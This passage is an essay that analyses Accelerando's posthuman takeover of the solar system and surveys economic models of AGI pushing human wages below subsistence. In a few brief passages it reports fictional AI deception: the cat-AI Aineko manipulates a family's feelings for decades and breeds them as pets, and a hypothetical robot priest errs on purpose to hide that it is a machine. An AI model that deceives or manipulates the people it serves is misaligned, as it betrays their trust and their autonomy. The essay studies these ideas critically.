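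A commenter under *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* argues that leaving Economics 2.0 even briefly would be close to suicide for anyone who depends on it. Sending a probe would also be unprofitable, since the economy would have changed a billion times over before the probe arrived.

Compound growth could make this argument very strong. If wealth near the sun doubled every year and a probe took sixty years to bring in anything, the same resources would grow 2⁶⁰ times at home. The probe would have to return about a billion billion times the resources spent on it, which is more than any nearby star is worth.

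The 2025 post objects that if a single powerful mind decides to expand, even the dim brown dwarfs are no longer safe. In the discussion, the writer asks why there are no pioneers like the Pilgrims, who would rather rule an empty star system than live in the slums of a crowded one. Such a pioneer wouldn't care about the return on investment at home. The probe wouldn't need many resources either, since Amber sent one from a small kingdom with the energy of one moon.

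Stross's novel supports this. The routers are machines that copy themselves and spread from one brown dwarf to the next, so somebody did once send out a replicator, though it doesn't eat everything it finds. Sirhan hears that the Vile Offspring are sending a starship to a router. Far away, something appears to be mining the stars of an entire supercluster of galaxies. Staying home seems to be common in the novel, but the refugees have to worry about the exceptions. The hope that a superintelligence might care enough to spare Earth has the same problem. One that cared wouldn't help much if another took the sunlight, unless it could stop the other.

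The commenter who set out the bandwidth argument doesn't believe it, for a different reason. Even if every mind near the sun cares only about the next moment, a chain of contracts could give a distant star a value today. Each contract is valuable because its holder can soon exchange it for the next, and the last is a claim on the star. Similarly, foresters who won't live to see their oaks mature can already profit from planting them by selling the young woodland to buyers who expect to resell it.

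This deals with short-sightedness but not with fast growth. Each buyer in the chain wants to earn as much as they could elsewhere, so the first contract for a star sixty years away is worth almost nothing if money doubles every year. The contracts also have to remain enforceable, and Economics 2.0 is in decline within a decade or two of replacing capitalism.

But wealth that depends on computronium can't keep doubling once the matter runs out. Growth near the sun would then slow, and a star sixty years away would start to look like a reasonable investment. The refugees would therefore be least safe just after the Vile Offspring had used up the solar system's matter.

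## Whether the novel shows peaceful competition or extermination

Nobody in *Accelerando* fights a war against the Vile Offspring, but summarizing the book as a competition that humans lose leaves out the end of Earth. There are probably still billions of people on Earth in chapter 8, and by chapter 9 the planet is gone. The novel doesn't say what happened to those people, but Stross has since said twice that most of humanity dies.

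### A war predicted but never shown

The one large war in the bulletins is between humans. In the 2040s India and Pakistan attack each other with nuclear missiles, and American and European satellites stop most of them. The online attacks that follow include images that crash the brain of anyone who looks at them. Somebody later discovers that a simple filter stops nine out of ten of these images.

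The bulletin for the 2050s predicts a war over Earth's matter. The next bulletin is for the 2070s, so such a war could have been fought in between. If it was, it probably didn't kill a large share of humanity. About ten billion humans are alive at the height of the change and about eleven billion in the 2070s, although the later figure includes people in "various states of life and undeath".

Nobody in *Survivor*, the last chapter of *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), mentions a war with the Vile Offspring, though the chapter would be a natural place to look back on one. It is set about 180 years after the refugees left. Manfred, who has been dead for most of that time, gets a briefing on what he missed. A small boy's software double lives in a simulation of New York on the morning of 11 September 2001.

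The nearest thing to a battle comes at the end of chapter 7, when Pamela flies out in an antique space capsule to meet the bailiffs. A double flash follows, and a mushroom cloud of methane rises from Saturn's atmosphere. By then the Slug may already have got past the bailiffs' defences, and Aineko expects a bubble and a crash in Economics 2.0 within twelve hours. The most damaging attack by either side in the novel may therefore be the human one on Economics 2.0.

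The novel also shows plenty of hostility. The bulletin for the 2080s describes the latest posthumans as "less overtly hostile to humans" than the generations of the fifties and seventies, which implies that those generations were overtly hostile, but it doesn't say what they did. The leaflet for new arrivals at Saturn says that the city exists partly to preserve human-equivalent minds "in the face of external aggression", and that citizens have a duty to defend it. The narration calls the coming end of the settlement "the Demolition". Amber tells shop assistants that everyone must leave before the Vile Offspring decide to "reprocess us into computronium". As a candidate promoting a starship, she has a reason to stress the danger, but her opponents also expect to have to retreat eventually.

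Much of the destruction needs no hostility. People can flood a valley to make a reservoir without disliking the villagers, though they normally move them out first. In chapter 5, clouds of tiny airborne machines form towers larger than cyclones and remove the last traces of human civilization from most of Europe and the North American coasts. This doesn't fit very well with chapter 8, where the Louvre is still intact. The bulletin for the 2050s forecasts that in a few centuries biological life will die out within a light year or so of the sun, because Matrioshka brains are "intrinsically hostile environments for fleshy life".

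### The people still on Earth

It isn't clear that anyone moved the people of Earth. The bulletin for the 2080s gives the human population as either six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether copies of posthumans and the simulated dead count as people. Most of those with bodies still live on Earth, where plants are already starving for light. Saturn has a few million people, about one in a thousand by the lower figure. When the last chapter opens, the solar system is "off-limits to meatbodies".

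Some people evidently joined the minds around the sun. The Franklins, a group of people who share one personality, "vanished into the solar Matrioshka brain", and Manfred doesn't seem to think anyone forced them. Others may have followed the refugees, since the space elevators on Earth could have carried passengers, though the bulletin mentions only matter.

Everyone could have been evacuated as data, since a stored mind takes up almost no room. But many of the people who still had bodies by then had refused for decades to let a machine copy their brains. In the 2050s, billions of them rejected uploading, and their leaders denounced uploads as soulless. If the Vile Offspring did offer them this way out, many would have turned it down. The novel is compatible with anything from a nearly complete rescue to several billion deaths, though the deaths seem more likely.

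The novel's population figure also falls, without explanation, from eleven billion in the 2070s to six billion in the 2080s. The cause could be a famine or, equally, a change in definitions, since the first figure includes the undead and the second may not.

In the last chapter, everyone in the new habitats gets free food and clothes, because the basics of life are cheap and "to withhold them would be tantamount to homicide". By that standard, the Vile Offspring do something worse than withhold a gift, because they cut off sunlight that people on Earth already had and that was only a small fraction of the sun's output. Even if nobody fired a shot, "peaceful competition" is a poor description of the end of Earth, though it fairly describes how Amber's kingdom at Jupiter failed.

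### Stross's later statements

In a 2013 "crib sheet" on his blog, Stross wrote that horrible things happen in the background of what looks like an optimistic novel. Most of humanity dies, and the Vile Offspring then resurrect people arbitrarily and "in mutilated form". Capitalism eats everything, and competition goes so far that mere humans can't keep up. Like the dodo, he wrote, we become "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource".

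The dodo is an apt comparison because it went extinct without anyone setting out to exterminate it. Sailors ate some of the birds, but the pigs, rats and monkeys that arrived on their ships and ate the eggs probably did more harm.

Stross said much the same in 2025, in a comment under *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*. He wrote that the Vile Offspring "inherently out-compete us and then render us mostly extinct", so he treats extinction as a result of competition. By chapter 8, he adds, most of humanity is dead and the only survivors are refugees in the far corners of the solar system.

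Stross's statement contradicts chapter 8, where most people with bodies are still on Earth. He may have been thinking of the end of the chapter, counting uploads as dead, or misremembering a book he had finished more than twenty years earlier. In the same sentence he names the Wunch as the first to out-compete us, but in the novel they are a band of alien thieves whom Amber's crew meet and defeat at the router, three light years from home.

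The resurrections in the crib sheet don't quite match the book either. The resimulated people who reach Saturn are new minds modelled on well-documented historical figures, and they know nothing of the singularity or come from before it. Their memories have suspicious gaps, which might be what Stross means by mutilation. But the Vile Offspring don't bring back most of the billions who were on Earth in the 2080s.

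Both statements are good evidence of what Stross meant, and they fill a gap in the novel. Where they contradict a figure in the novel, it seems better to go by the novel.

### Are the survivors real?

Stross's claim that Aineko is only simulating the survivors in the last chapter is harder to assess. If he is right, humans have no refuge, and the novel's one example of people living beyond the reach of the Vile Offspring is an illusion.

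The chapter gives this some support. When Manfred looks around the habitat, the narration calls it "meatspace, or a reasonable simulation thereof". Pamela is there, although she died at Saturn and, according to her grandson Sirhan, never believed in backups. Aineko has rebuilt her from its own memory. Aineko describes the Macx family as interesting pets it has been breeding as a hobby, and admits manipulating their feelings for decades. Asked whether their memories are their own, it says that everything they remember is true but didn't necessarily happen.

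The plot of the same chapter counts against it. Aineko has received a message from the far edge of the router network, supposedly from another copy of Manfred, and fears it may be an attack. To test the message, Aineko wants to run a copy of Manfred alongside it in a sealed simulation, let him decide whether it is genuine, and destroy the simulation once he has answered yes or no. Aineko already has a model of Manfred but can't use it, because the model knows too much about Aineko and a hostile message could learn from it. It needs a Manfred "who hasn't been a part of me". The archive where Manfred is stored has resisted Aineko's attempts to copy him, so Aineko has to come and ask for a copy.

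None of this makes sense if Aineko is running the whole habitat. Aineko wouldn't need to ask an archive inside its own simulation for permission, and every Manfred in there would already be part of Aineko. Stross's claim would fit better if it applied only to the last few pages. Manfred says yes, a child promptly kills the cat's body, and everyone is free. Manfred suspects that Aineko staged this to give the family a sense of closure. He also suspects that another copy of him has probably died in the test by now, though he could be that copy without knowing it.

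Judging by the text alone, the refuge at the brown dwarf is probably real, though its inhabitants have good reason to doubt it. A defender of Stross could reply that Aineko is the narrator and that the explanation about the message is another lie. But then the narrator could also have lied about the population of Earth, or about the latest posthumans being less hostile, and no passage would count as evidence.

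### What "reasonably nice" means

Stross was answering *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post by Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon. A "takeoff" is the period when machine intelligence goes from roughly human to far beyond it. Arnold had noticed that people who hope for a slow takeoff mostly picture its early years, when something like a normal economy is still running. They imagine that defensive technology and a balance of power will keep it running. He wanted them to follow the same assumptions for another few decades, as the novel does.

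He thinks the story is more optimistic than is realistic, and about as optimistic as such a world could coherently be unless someone builds a powerful friendly AI that puts permanent safeguards in place. "Reasonably nice" is therefore close to an upper limit, and he isn't calling the outcome good. If even the best balance of power ends with a few refugees and no Earth, that is an argument against relying on one.

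In his postscript, Arnold doubts that so many humans would survive, even at the brown dwarfs. He also objects that Stross ignores what happens once someone owns all the matter. Minds could keep multiplying after resources stopped growing, and living standards would fall back towards subsistence (an argument he credits to Robin Hanson). He points out that nobody knows whether the Vile Offspring are conscious or have any other quality that would make them matter morally.

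Arnold's selection probably makes the book look gentler than it is. He cut most of the plot to avoid spoilers, and with it much of the menace, including armed bailiffs, a company that uses captured minds as money and a cat, Aineko, that breeds people. When Stross explained about Aineko, Arnold replied that he had missed or perhaps forgotten this and would keep it in mind on his current rereading.

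Stross's objection went beyond the word "nice". He now regards belief in a coming singularity as Christianity rebuilt by people who grew up with it and think they have left it behind. He didn't write the novel as a forecast and doesn't offer it as one today. Arnold can still use it, because a thought experiment can be useful even if its author thinks the premise is silly. A commenter on the post borrows C. S. Lewis's warning that every step before the last can look beneficial and the last can be fatal, which suits the novel well.

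### Capitalism perfected

One scholarly reading of *Accelerando* treats the Vile Offspring as the culmination of capitalism. Older stories about the singularity tend to promise freedom from work and suffering. On this reading, Stross instead examines what the singularity does to the economy and the environment, and renames it the "Vinge catastrophe" after the writer who popularized the idea. Capitalism survives the singularity and is perfected as a system of extreme exploitation, run by superintelligent programs, that people can neither understand nor resist.

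The bulletins seem to contradict this reading. In one, capitalism and communism are both "as obsolete as the divine right of kings", and in another capitalism has collapsed. The reading can still hold if only the human version collapsed, with its shareholders, wages and customers, while the drive to accumulate carried on without them. Stross's crib sheet suggests that he sees it this way too.

"Exploitation" fits less well. An exploiter, in the usual sense, lives off other people's work and so has a reason to keep them alive and working. The alien company that banks Amber does exploit her. The Vile Offspring may be exploiting the dead people they simulate, if they learn something useful from them. But the Offspring want the ground on Earth and have no use for anyone's labour there, which leaves the people living on it in a weaker position than underpaid workers, whose employers still need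 them.

It is also uncertain whether Economics 2.0 is a market. The bulletin for the 2070s calls it a set of "deterministic resource allocation algorithms", which sounds at least as much like central planning. In the last chapter, Pamela cites it as proof that posthumans are better than humans at cooperation. If she is right, the Vile Offspring might deal with one another peacefully and still be a disaster for everyone else. Reforming capitalism would then do little for humans, because their problem would be having no say in how a very efficient system used their planet.

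### Would it be a loss?

Even if humans died out, the minds that replaced them might carry on much of what humans cared about. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued for welcoming such a succession. He thought that culture had long mattered more to human progress than genes, and that intelligent machines could carry it further than people can. He saw the machines as our children in every way except biology. Parents expect their children to outlive them and hope that they will do better, so he concluded that we should give the machines a good start and step aside when we have nothing more to contribute.

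Stross knew Moravec's idea. In the bulletin for the 2050s, "the mind children" are converting the solar system's matter, and the name "Vile Offspring" turns the same metaphor into an insult. Events in part of the novel support Moravec's view. Once the change has passed its peak, the inner system holds a million human civilizations in simulated worlds. Its inhabitants have abolished death, and they adapt human nature where they need to. Someone who cared about the number of happy lives, and didn't mind whether they were simulated, could reasonably prefer this to the Earth of 2005.

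It doesn't last. By the 2080s the dominant minds are much more alien, and in the last chapter the galaxy is littered with burned-out Matrioshka brains whose entire civilizations died with them. Amber's explanation in chapter 7 is that Economics 2.0 or one of its successors normally arrives and "wipes out the creators". She thinks this happens when an economy gets better at redistributing existing wealth than its members are at inventing new wealth. On her account, the mind children are in the same danger as their parents.

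Moravec's comparison also leaves out how the parents die. Human children generally wait for their parents to die before inheriting the house. A world full of flourishing successors could be better than ours overall and still have begun with the starvation of several billion people who had not agreed to it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about the successors themselves. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he starts from the fact that much of what makes life worth living, such as music, jokes, play and idle conversation, takes time and energy. These activities may have lasted because they helped our ancestors impress mates and allies. Uploads can be edited and copied, and those that cut these activities out would get more work done and could afford more copies of themselves, so they would eventually make up nearly the whole population.

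Bostrom describes two ways this could end. In one, the surviving minds are conscious but do nothing except repetitive work. In the other, uploads save money by handing one mental function after another to specialized modules, until the modules are trading with each other and nobody is left whose life could go well or badly. Each step can be voluntary and even sensible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he later used the phrase "Disneyland without children" for the second outcome, a society of economic and technical marvels with nobody left to enjoy them.

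*Accelerando* comes close to this in places. Joining Economics 2.0 requires "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". In chapter 8, published the same year as Bostrom's paper, the minds around the sun consist of "personality modules" that "form and re-form" in the cloud of processors. The ruined alien brain, where companies still trade after its builders have gone, closely resembles Bostrom's empty theme park.

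His remedy was a top-level coordinating body strong enough to stop the cheaper minds from crowding out the others, though such a body would have obvious dangers of its own. The novel has nothing like it, which fits Arnold's complaint about balances of power.

Bostrom's worst case depends on consciousness using up resources without being necessary to a mind. The best reply in the novel comes from Pamela, or Aineko's copy of her. She says consciousness began as an arms race. A cat that can predict which way a mouse will run catches more mice, and a mouse that can predict the cat lives longer. Social apes used the same skill to work together and then applied it to themselves. Posthumans have more of it, which makes them "fundamentally better consciousness engines" than people. If competition produced consciousness because it was useful, further competition might well preserve it.

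This is a decent argument about the ability to model minds, but it is less clear that feeling has to come with that ability. A program could predict a mouse's behaviour perfectly and experience nothing. Pamela's description of human consciousness includes modelling one's own inner states, but that too might be possible without experience. The narrator says at one point that the solar system is "rising to consciousness", while Amber says the companies that take over elsewhere swarm mindlessly, like bacteria. The novel never settles which of these the Vile Offspring resemble more.

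Even so, the Vile Offspring's solar system probably isn't empty of conscious experience. They are working through all possible human experiences "from the inside out", and by the 2080s each gram of their matter needs only a few minutes to simulate every life a given person might have had. The people they send to Saturn are conscious and remember lives they believe were real. If the simulated lives are conscious too, the Matrioshka brain contains far more human experience than Earth ever did, whatever its owners feel. But all possible experiences include all the terrible ones, and the people being simulated can't ask to leave.

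## Whether people can be priced out: wages, trade and rent

People could lose their place on Earth without anyone breaking a law, if they could no longer earn enough to pay for food and housing. Several economists have modelled what would happen to wages if machines could do all human work. Their results range from explosive wage growth to wages too low to survive on, mainly because the economists make different assumptions about what stays scarce and how fast technology improves.

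### The most a person can earn

Suppose a machine costs *c* dollars an hour, counting hardware, power and repairs, and makes *q_m* units of something in that time, while a person makes *q_h*. Each unit costs *c* / *q_m* when the machine makes it, so the most that anyone will pay the person for an hour is

*c* × *q_h* / *q_m*.

The baker's assistant bakes five loaves an hour. If a robot bakery costs $20 an hour to run and bakes 400 loaves in that time, each loaf costs 5 cents, and her baking is worth at most 25 cents an hour. If food and a room cost her $3 for every hour she works, she would need to earn 60 cents a loaf to cover them, so she can't live on her wage.

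The formula favors her in one respect, because it treats several hours of poor work as equal to one hour of good work. That works for baking loaves, but a patient who can get a correct diagnosis cheaply may not want five mediocre ones, even for free.

The ceiling can fall quickly. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a page of estimates from the research organization Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If a job consisted entirely of tasks like those in Epoch's tests, a ceiling of $20 an hour would drop to about $1.50 after one year and 12 cents after two. Few jobs consist entirely of such tasks, because the tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill.

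### Rent and the price of food

Higher energy prices change the comparison less than one might expect. Suppose energy is the only cost of running the robot and feeding the assistant. If its price doubles, her living costs double, but so do the cost of the robot's loaves and the most she can earn. Whatever the price of energy, she can live on her wage only if she bakes at least as many loaves per unit of energy as the robot.

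People would probably lose that contest eventually. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He argues that AGIs could out-produce people even if their hardware were no more energy-efficient than biology, because people get tired, are often lazy and can't concentrate for long.

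Food adds to the human handicap. A body uses 100 watts around the clock, which is equivalent to 300 watts over an eight-hour working day. Crops store only about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, so feeding one worker takes some 30 kilowatts of sunlight, averaged over the same eight hours. A solar panel could turn the same light into about 6 kilowatts of electricity for a machine.

Land affects wages and living costs differently, because investors can't make more of it. Barnett's model for this is

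*Y* = *A* × *L^a* × *K^b* × *W^d*, with *a* + *b* + *d* = 1.

Output (*Y*) depends on technology (*A*), labour (*L*, which includes AGIs), capital such as factories (*K*), and land or anything else in fixed supply (*W*). Competition sets the wage at what one more worker adds to output. Barnett gives no value for *d*, the share of income that goes to landowners, but suppose it is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, output grows only 500-fold, so wages halve and the rent on a field rises 500-fold.

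A worker whose pay used to rent a thousand square metres of land can now rent only one square metre. She might get by on half her old wage if she only had to buy manufactured goods, but growing her food takes land. Better technology raises wages and rents together in this model, so it doesn't let her rent any more land. It helps her only if she can live on less land or if the other things she buys get cheaper.

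In Barnett's illustration, AGIs bid up the price of land throughout the solar system because they can use the same resources to run computers. Eventually humans can't earn enough to eat, so Earth would lose its human population without an invasion.

Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up for years, perhaps long after AGI arrives, but not permanently. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation runs out, he expects scarcity to push wages down. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his own guesses, not outputs of the model.

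### The reply from comparative advantage

The best-known reply is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics blogger Noah Smith. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but still thinks the great majority could have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage. Computing power is limited, so its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people.

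His example is a doctor's appointment, and he kept it when he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026. An AI can provide an appointment worth $1,000 and a human doctor one worth $200. But the computing power for the AI's appointment could earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering instead. Using it on the patient would earn $1,000 less, so the human doctor gets the work.

The human doctor's job depends on the computing power being able to earn that $2,000 elsewhere. If chips became so plentiful that it could earn only $500, using it for appointments would be profitable, and few patients would still choose the human. Smith answers that abundance never makes comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society finds more uses for AI and bids up its price. He is right that machine time will always have some alternative use, but that use may not be valuable enough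 to keep a human doctor in work.

Others have made this objection more generally. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a February 2026 essay, points out that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, argues that the principle's simplifying assumptions do not hold in a world with very capable AI.

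Computing power is limited at present. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, compared with more than three billion workers in the world. But the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so the limit may not protect workers whose jobs a cheaper model can do.

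Smith's argument is more conditional than his title suggests. He concedes that AI and people both need energy, and that AI's owners could bid up energy prices until people can't afford food. If more energy were all it took to get more computing power, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. He doubts this will happen because computing power is also limited by chip factories, whose cost doubles every four years, and because governments would probably step in before people starved. In 2026 he wrote that his argument amounts to a case for some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy that people need.

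Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that people could become unable to afford food if AI competes with them for land and energy. Smith thinks limits specific to AI, such as scarce chips, could prevent this, while Barnett hopes mainly that innovation will, and only for a time. In *Accelerando*, the minds around the sun can turn almost any matter and sunlight into computing power, and no human government can limit them. Smith also assumes people own the AI and receive its profits, while Stross's companies own themselves.

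### A trade worth three seconds

Comparative advantage can also fail in a way more relevant to Economics 2.0. Suppose that in an hour a machine mind can make 1,000 units of good X or 1,000 of good Y, and a person can make 1 of X or 0.1 of Y. The machine is a thousand times better at X but ten thousand times better at Y, so the person should make X.

The X she makes in an hour saves the machine 3.6 seconds, in which it can make 1 Y, so it would pay up to 1 Y for her X. She would accept anything over 0.1 Y, the amount she could have made herself in that hour. The machine can make 0.1 Y in 0.36 seconds, which leaves a gain of 3.24 seconds of machine time for them to share. If transaction costs exceed that, no price makes both sides better off and they don't trade.

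If the machine becomes a thousand times better at both goods, the range of possible prices stays the same and she could still earn up to 1 Y an hour, but the gain from the trade shrinks to 3.24 milliseconds. She may lose the work even though she is no worse at it and hasn't asked for more. Lowering her price won't save the job, because the most she can offer is the whole gain of 3.24 milliseconds.

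Being priced out of work is different from being badly paid. An employer still loses something if a badly paid worker leaves, and a subsidy or cheaper housing might be enough for her to get by. Someone who costs more to deal with than her work can save has no employer to subsidize.

Speed alone doesn't have to end the trade. If the first machine's only advantage is that it does everything, including negotiating, a thousand times as fast as a person, then it can do as much in 3.24 seconds as a person can in 54 minutes, which is plenty of time to check an hour's work. Trade stops only if some of the costs of trading don't shrink as the machine gets faster. For example, a mistake by the human could hold up thousands of faster workers, and a case before a human judge takes months however quickly one side can read.

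Time spent only once matters less. The first machine could spend a minute drafting a contract, recover that time after about nineteen hours of the human's work, and offer the same contract to a billion other people. Cheaper software might also act as an interpreter. The human stays excluded only if the trouble of dealing with her recurs with every job, or if she cannot keep her side of the bargain.

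People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, and guesses that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for around $5 a day. On her account, we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want. A superintelligence could tell us what it wants, so it might well hire us.

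But a shared language might not be enough. To be useful as a cleaner, an ant would have to understand a task about as well as a dog does and adapt when somebody moved the tables. People understand and adapt well enough for such work, but work in a more advanced economy could require more of both.

Economics 2.0 seems to have such a threshold, since humans can't join it without surgery on the mind. Nobody in the novel works for the Vile Offspring at miserable wages, though we would expect the settlers to do so if low pay were the main problem. Amber's kingdom at Jupiter suffered from bad prices, but it was still trading then.

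Exclusion even has an advantage, because the wage ceiling applies only where customers can buy the machine's work instead. The baker's assistant can still sell bread to other people who can't trade with the robot bakery. Humans at Saturn can earn a living by trading with one another in this way for as long as they have somewhere to do it.

### Why wages may rise before they fall

For two centuries machines have mostly raised wages, so a model that predicts falling wages has to explain why that hasn't happened yet. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, offers an explanation. In his account, different jobs support one another, so a computer that does the accounts well makes the sales staff more valuable. But within a single job, a computer can replace a person. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs that suit them best, and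 wages rise. As they get cheaper, they take over more jobs, until the effect of replacing some workers outweighs the effect of making others more valuable, and wages fall.

In his simplest version, the price of computers halves every two years, and investors build as many machine workers as will pay for themselves. Once the machines are worth building, wages fall as fast as the price of computers, so a salary of $50,000 would shrink to about $50 in twenty years. The economy grows by 45% a year instead of 4.3%, doubling every eighteen months instead of every sixteen years.

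Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank the tasks in human work by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines can do more of the tasks, and displaced workers crowd into the ones that remain, which pushes wages down. Investment pushes wages up, because more machines doing the easy tasks make the hard ones more valuable. Their four simulations show that the effect on wages depends on which process is faster.

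| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then slow progress on the rest | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

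In this model's baseline scenario, wages collapse while there are still tasks only humans can do, because too many workers compete for too few of them. Those tasks can keep wages up only if they employ nearly everyone. Smith cites the model but reads it slightly too hopefully, as a warning that wages will do well while a few human-only jobs are left and then drop suddenly.

The "collapse" in wages is also milder here than in Hanson's model. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a little over a third as much, and stays there while output grows by 18% a year. Many people in rich countries could survive on a third of their wages, though everyone who owned machines would become far richer than them.

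Scarce materials make the outcome worse. When Korinek and Suh add a factor in fixed supply, such as minerals or sunlight, and give it a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in their business-as-usual scenario. After twenty-five years, a worker is worth no more than the machine that could replace her. With their usual values for impatience and wear on equipment, the wage eventually settles at 0.14 instead of 0.5.

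### A friendlier result, and what it leaves out

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that machines will be able to do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. In his model, average wages still end up higher than they were before AGI.

He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature, doesn't. Aghion and Jones had similarly observed that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on what is essential and hard to improve. A fixed number of people can't supply an ever-growing amount of bottleneck work, so machines eventually do all of it, perhaps with some human help. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only where they charge less than the computing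 power to do it would cost.

A person's work is then worth at most the computing power it saves, which is the same wage ceiling as before. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and cites an estimate that all computers together could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. On those figures, the wages of eight billion people would be less than a trillion-trillionth of total income.

He still expects workers as a group to gain. If AGI made them worse off, some could set up a zone without it and produce as much as they did before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much.

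This differs from Korinek and Suh's result, in which workers lose almost two thirds of their pay, because the two models start from different economies. Korinek and Suh's workers end up earning exactly what they could produce without machines. They earned more before because machines did the easy tasks for them, but the owners of those machines have since found uses for them that compete with workers. Restrepo's economy has no machines before AGI, so his workers have no such help to lose. Korinek and Suh's starting point is much closer to today's economy.

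The zone also needs land and energy, and it would have to bid for them against the AGI economy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, although he expects AGI to increase the supply of both. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, which is much more reassuring for landowners than for their tenants.

Stross's Saturn is a zone of this kind, and it is secure only until the Vile Offspring want the planet.

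The models also differ on how much one more machine is worth. In Hanson's example, doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Investors keep building machines because the machines keep getting cheaper, and wages fall with the value of the latest machine. In Restrepo's model, output grows in proportion to computing power, so machine time keeps its value, and so does the human work that replaces it. Hanson's assumption seems better suited to a crowded solar system, though even there physical limits would eventually stop computers from getting cheaper and the wage ceiling from falling. Barnett expects the ceiling to settle at the cost of running an AGI.

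Machines that do research could reverse the fall in wages. In another version of their model, Korinek and Suh let AI improve technology as well as make goods. Output and wages then grow explosively, even though a worker is still worth no more than a machine. They expect fixed resources to slow this growth eventually but don't model the two effects together. Barnett's limit on innovation suggests that scarcity will outweigh innovation in the very long run, and people could still be harmed in the meantime if wages fall first.

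How suddenly wages change depends on what is holding AI back. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's *Discussion* (2026) of Restrepo's paper highlights his finding that wages adjust smoothly if firms are waiting for computing power and abruptly if they are waiting for better AI. In the second case, the chips are already there, so a whole occupation can lose its advantage at once. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes from the range of Korinek and Suh's scenarios that economic policy will have to adapt as events unfold.

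### Work that only people can do

Machines put no ceiling on the pay for a job they can't do at any price. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises one possible source of such jobs, the "relational sector", where customers value the human being as well as the result.

In Hanson's model, rich people might want real humans to serve them as a mark of status, and a fairly small amount of this work could change what happens to wages. If the share of income going to human labour fell from 25% to 5% and then held, wages would rise with the economy again. Growth would be a little slower, with output doubling every 27 months instead of every 18.

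Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing after machines can do everything if society chooses to keep enough jobs human, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. They call these "nostalgic jobs". A government could also slow automation by law. In their 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start doing this around year 14. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output it could have had.

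Restrepo doubts that customers will insist on humans. He asks whether you would still go to a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew you perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. If enough computing power can always make up for the missing human, even this work has a wage ceiling, though perhaps a high one.

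His examples suit his argument, because a patient mostly wants to get better. The argument is less convincing for a wedding guest or a chess opponent. Machines have played better chess than people for decades, but people still watch each other play. Priests may be easier to replace than they seem, though. Korinek and Suh mention a possible robot priest that occasionally makes mistakes on purpose so that nobody notices it is a robot.

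There may also not be enough of these jobs. *On comparative advantage and AGI* predicts that people will want humans for entertainment, professional sport and companionship, but notes that no economic law makes the number of jobs match the number of people who want one. The best performers could take most of the work, especially if they can copy themselves. In *Accelerando*, three copies of one shop assistant serve Amber at Saturn. Each copy is human enough for a customer who wants a human, so one person fills jobs that could have gone to three.

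Whether people can afford rent also depends on who their customers are. They can earn a living by cutting one another's hair, but haircuts are no use to a landlord who isn't human and wants the land for computers. To keep up with rising rents, humans as a group have to sell something to their rival bidders or own some of what is getting more expensive. The lobsters' demand for human explorers is a promising market, but lobsters are its only customers.

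### Horses

Horses are the standard warning that people could be priced out. Carriages made them more useful, and then cars replaced them. They presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but it didn't save them. Smith explains that although feed got cheaper, city land for stables and the time of the people who looked after horses became so valuable that a horse's work no longer covered the cost of its keep.

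Horses could do only a few kinds of work, while people can retrain. This has protected workers from earlier machines, but it may not protect them from AGI, which by Barnett's definition can do the new jobs too. Politics is a better reason for hope. People, unlike horses, can vote to limit the machines that replace them, and Smith thinks most governments would act if AI threatened to starve their citizens. Governments would have to act while they were still strong enough to enforce the limit.

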